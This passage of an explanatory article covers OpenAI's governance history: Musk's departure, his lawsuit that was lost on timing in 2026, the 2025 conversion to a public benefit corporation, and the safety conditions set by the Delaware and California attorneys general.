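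The three nonprofits in E134 all competed with Microsoft without needing investors. Wikipedia relied on volunteer work and donations, and it outlasted Encarta, the encyclopedia Microsoft discontinued in 2009. Many companies paid their own engineers to improve Linux, the free operating system that competed with Windows on servers, and the Linux Foundation relied largely on corporate membership fees. Microsoft joined the foundation in 2016. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser took users from Internet Explorer, has the structure most like OpenAI's because a nonprofit foundation owns a taxable company. That company has no outside shareholders because Google pays it a lot of money to be Firefox's default search engine. Google therefore has no vote at Mozilla but could severely damage it by leaving, much as Microsoft could at OpenAI.

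Elections like Wikipedia's could have made OpenAI's directors more accountable, but they would not have paid for its computing. After the crisis, according to Chicago Booth Review, OpenAI's new board announced that the mission would require far more capital. The board then began changing OpenAI's structure to raise that money.

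## Musk's break with OpenAI, his lawsuit and the for-profit conversion

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, while its new board was starting to plan for more capital. He accused it of turning a charity he had funded into a business. He had left OpenAI's board six years earlier. The April 2023 video probably covered his departure, since it dealt with OpenAI's growth and the disputes among its backers, but how Chen explained it is unknown. No published description of a 硅谷101 programme is known to discuss the lawsuit or the conversion. The programme closest in date to the lawsuit is podcast E142, released a week after it on 7 March 2024. Its description is about whether Musk's AI company, xAI, is worth $20 billion if it can use data from Twitter, Tesla and the brain-implant company Neuralink.

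### Why Musk left

In February 2018, OpenAI said Musk was leaving to avoid a conflict of interest, because Tesla was doing more AI work. In March 2023, a month before the video came out, Semafor gave a different explanation, reporting that Musk had tried to take over OpenAI and left when the other founders refused.

Emails released through the lawsuit mostly support Semafor's version. In autumn 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk replied that they should either start their own company or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Early in 2018,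 Musk backed a plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. The others turned this down too, and he left.

OpenAI uses these emails to argue that Musk didn't object to a for-profit company as long as he ran it. Musk argues that he gave money to a charity, was told it would remain one, and then watched its leaders get rich. The emails support part of each story. They show that Musk was willing to give up the pure nonprofit, which makes it hard to believe that the legal form mattered most to him. But agreeing to one for-profit plan in 2017 isn't the same as agreeing to any later one, and the founders did tell him that the nonprofit would continue.

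A November 2017 entry in Brockman's private journal, which became evidence in the case, is more awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". The entry could be a confession, or could show him hesitating to make a promise he might not keep. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company 16 months later.

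On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI attributes the lawsuit to "jealousy, regret for walking away from OpenAI" and a wish to derail a competitor. Musk founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023, so he did have a commercial interest. But his motives don't make his claim invalid or determine what OpenAI promised its donors.

### From the first filing to the trial

Musk filed his first suit in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He said OpenAI had broken a "founding agreement" to develop AGI as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. No single signed contract with that name existed, so his lawyers pieced the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's incorporation papers. Musk withdrew the suit that June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it.

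Musk sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. In November he asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion during the case. She refused in March 2025 but offered him an early trial, because she considered some of the questions serious. In *Emergency pod*, a podcast interview about her order, Rose Chan Loui said the judge could appoint a "special interest party" if she thought the state attorney general was failing to protect the public. The attorney general normally has that job, since a charity has no owners who could sue. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025.

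The same month, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard on Musk's side. They said OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control as a selling point when recruiting staff. OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down.

By the time of the trial, two claims against OpenAI were left:

- **Breach of charitable trust.** A donor who gives money for a particular charitable purpose can create a trust, which obliges the recipient to use the money for that purpose. Musk had to show that his donations came with such terms and that OpenAI broke them. OpenAI's lawyers said he had attached no conditions.
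- **Unjust enrichment.** This claim asks a court to take away a gain that someone shouldn't have kept. The amount depends on what the defendant gained, not on what the plaintiff lost.

The second claim allowed Musk to seek up to $134 billion, roughly 3,000 times the approximately $44 million he had given between 2016 and 2020. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. He also wanted Altman off the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

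Fudan University's *Musk v. OpenAI* (2026), a commentary published two days after the verdict, describes Musk's case as one of breach of contract and fraud. He had made both accusations in earlier filings, but neither claim reached the jury.

### Why Musk lost

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 with jury selection. That day Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, called it a trial "almost no one thinks Musk can win". Musk testified for three days. The judge ruled that AI's danger to human survival was outside the scope of the case, which limited the testimony of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Musk's witnesses.

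After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced a "smoking-gun" message or contract. The judge said the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they didn't have to choose between the two histories. The judge accepted their finding, saying a substantial amount of evidence supported it. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

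Most lawsuits have a legal filing deadline, usually counted from when the plaintiff knows, or should know, about the harm. With a three-year deadline, for example, a suit filed in August 2024 would be too late if Musk had good reason to sue before August 2021. By then OpenAI had publicly announced its capped-profit company and taken Microsoft's first $1 billion. Altman had sent Musk the planned terms of that company in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

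Musk's answer was that he had trusted Altman's reassurances and had understood what was happening only later. His messages give this some support. In October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he complained to Altman of a "bait and switch", as if he had just found out. But because of the deadline for suing, presenting OpenAI's betrayal in 2019 and 2020 as obvious weakened his excuse for waiting until 2024.

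According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their form and never reached the accusations themselves. The verdict therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises.

A full win for Musk also wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI still works for the benefit of humanity, because the court would have decided only what terms came with his donations. A company could honour every condition a donor set and still develop AGI recklessly, or break those conditions for reasons that turned out well for the public.

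Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying the verdict set "a precedent to loot charities". No ruling on such an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. An appeal would probably concern the deadline, so winning it would probably only get him another trial. xAI has a separate case before the same court. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company filed notice of appeal that July after a judge dismissed its claim that OpenAI had taken trade secrets.

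### The plan to convert, and the retreat

In December 2024, while Musk was suing over its structure, OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would run OpenAI's business by itself. The nonprofit would give up control, receive some of the shares, and hire staff to run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

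OpenAI said it needed to restructure because investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could reduce its part of the 2025 funding round if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year.

The main legal problem was that the nonprofit would give up control of a leading AI company, which is an unusually direct way of making sure AGI benefits everyone. Grants to hospitals and schools are worthwhile, but they serve a different purpose. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, a February 2025 interview, Chan Loui discussed whether OpenAI could suddenly change its charitable purpose in this way.

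An offer from Musk prompted that interview. On 10 February 2025, he and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the bid within days, but it still caused trouble for OpenAI, because a charity has to get a fair price for anything valuable it gives up. Press reports had put the nonprofit's expected compensation at around $40 billion, and regulators could now ask why it should accept less than half of what someone had offered. OpenAI could reply that selling to a competitor would not serve the mission at any price.

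Understanding AI had argued that perhaps only two people could stop the conversion: Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so both had the authority to make sure its charitable assets were used for their intended purpose. Unlike Musk, neither had to prove that they had personally been promised anything.

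On 5 May 2025, after talks with the offices of both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the central part of its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control, though it would still turn the company into a public benefit corporation. In *Not a Normal Company*, Siegler thought OpenAI may have hoped this would end Musk's suit, but Musk's lawyer soon said it would continue. The suit may have contributed to the retreat by drawing attention to the conversion, but the attorneys general had more direct power, and OpenAI mentioned them in its announcement.

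### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. At the time, investors valued the company at about $500 billion, so the nonprofit's 26 percent was worth about $130 billion and Microsoft's 27 percent about $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

| | November 2023 | Plan of December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people in charge of the company | The nonprofit's board | The company's shareholders | The nonprofit, which appoints and removes the company's directors |
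| Limit on investors' returns | Yes, set separately for each round | None | None |
| What the nonprofit gets | Whatever is left above the caps | Shares, in an amount not yet decided | 26 percent of the shares, and possibly more later |
| What Microsoft has | A capped claim on profits | Shares, in an amount not yet decided | About 27 percent of the shares |

Anything the 2023 videos said about capped returns is therefore out of date, as is any description of Microsoft as an investor without shares. Describing OpenAI as having a nonprofit board at the top would still be roughly right, though the nonprofit has been renamed and the company beneath it now has a separate board.

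The end of the profit caps was the largest financial change. Altman wrote in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He preferred a "normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. OpenAI never published the total of its caps. Suppose they added up to $1 trillion, that the nonprofit would have received everything above that, and that it keeps its 26 percent.

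| Total paid out to everyone | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. It gave up most of an enormous but unlikely fortune for a large stake that has value now. This would be a sensible trade for an ordinary charity, but it is harder to defend for OpenAI because the caps were designed for that unlikely case.

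The nonprofit kept a little of that protection. It holds a warrant that gives it extra shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. From a starting value of $500 billion, that means roughly $5 trillion or more. OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the nonprofit would receive, so the warrant's value is hard to estimate.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the conversion after OpenAI accepted several conditions. The most important requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding safety and security issues. If a model looked dangerous, for example, they couldn't justify releasing it by arguing that a delay would cost investors $10 billion.

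The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews the company's safety work. It can require changes and stop a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk tests. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to how it is governed.

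These controls improve on those of 2023 in some ways. The old board answered to nobody, while two public officials can now hold OpenAI to written commitments. The committee's power to hold back a model is also more practical than the board's power to fire Altman. A two-month delay to one model is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, so staff would have less reason to walk out and investors would lose only some revenue.

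The main weakness is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. When the conversion took effect, Altman and every other nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit is supposed to supervise the company's directors, so in practice they supervised themselves. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who weren't on the company's board, but two would still be a small minority.

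The committee also depends on what OpenAI tells it, as the old board did. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to close its Preparedness team, which may make the committee's work harder because it now has to get information about catastrophic risks from several groups. The attorneys general can demand documents, but their offices employ lawyers, not AI researchers, and would probably find out about a bad decision only after OpenAI had made it.

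The conditions are also narrower than what Altman once described. In the 2022 interview in which he called AGI an exception to capitalism, he said "all of humanity" deserved "a say over how it's used". Members of the public have no vote under the new structure. The special rule covers only safety and security, so on other matters, such as prices or who gets access to the most capable models, the directors can weigh shareholders' interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation can.

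By late 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's stake had fallen to about 22.5 percent and Microsoft's to about 23.3 percent, as OpenAI issued new shares. The Foundation's power to choose directors doesn't shrink with its stake, so it could own very little of the company and still control it. That prevents other shareholders from outvoting the Foundation on the mission, but, as in the 2023 structure, it also gives legal power to people with much less money at stake than those they govern.
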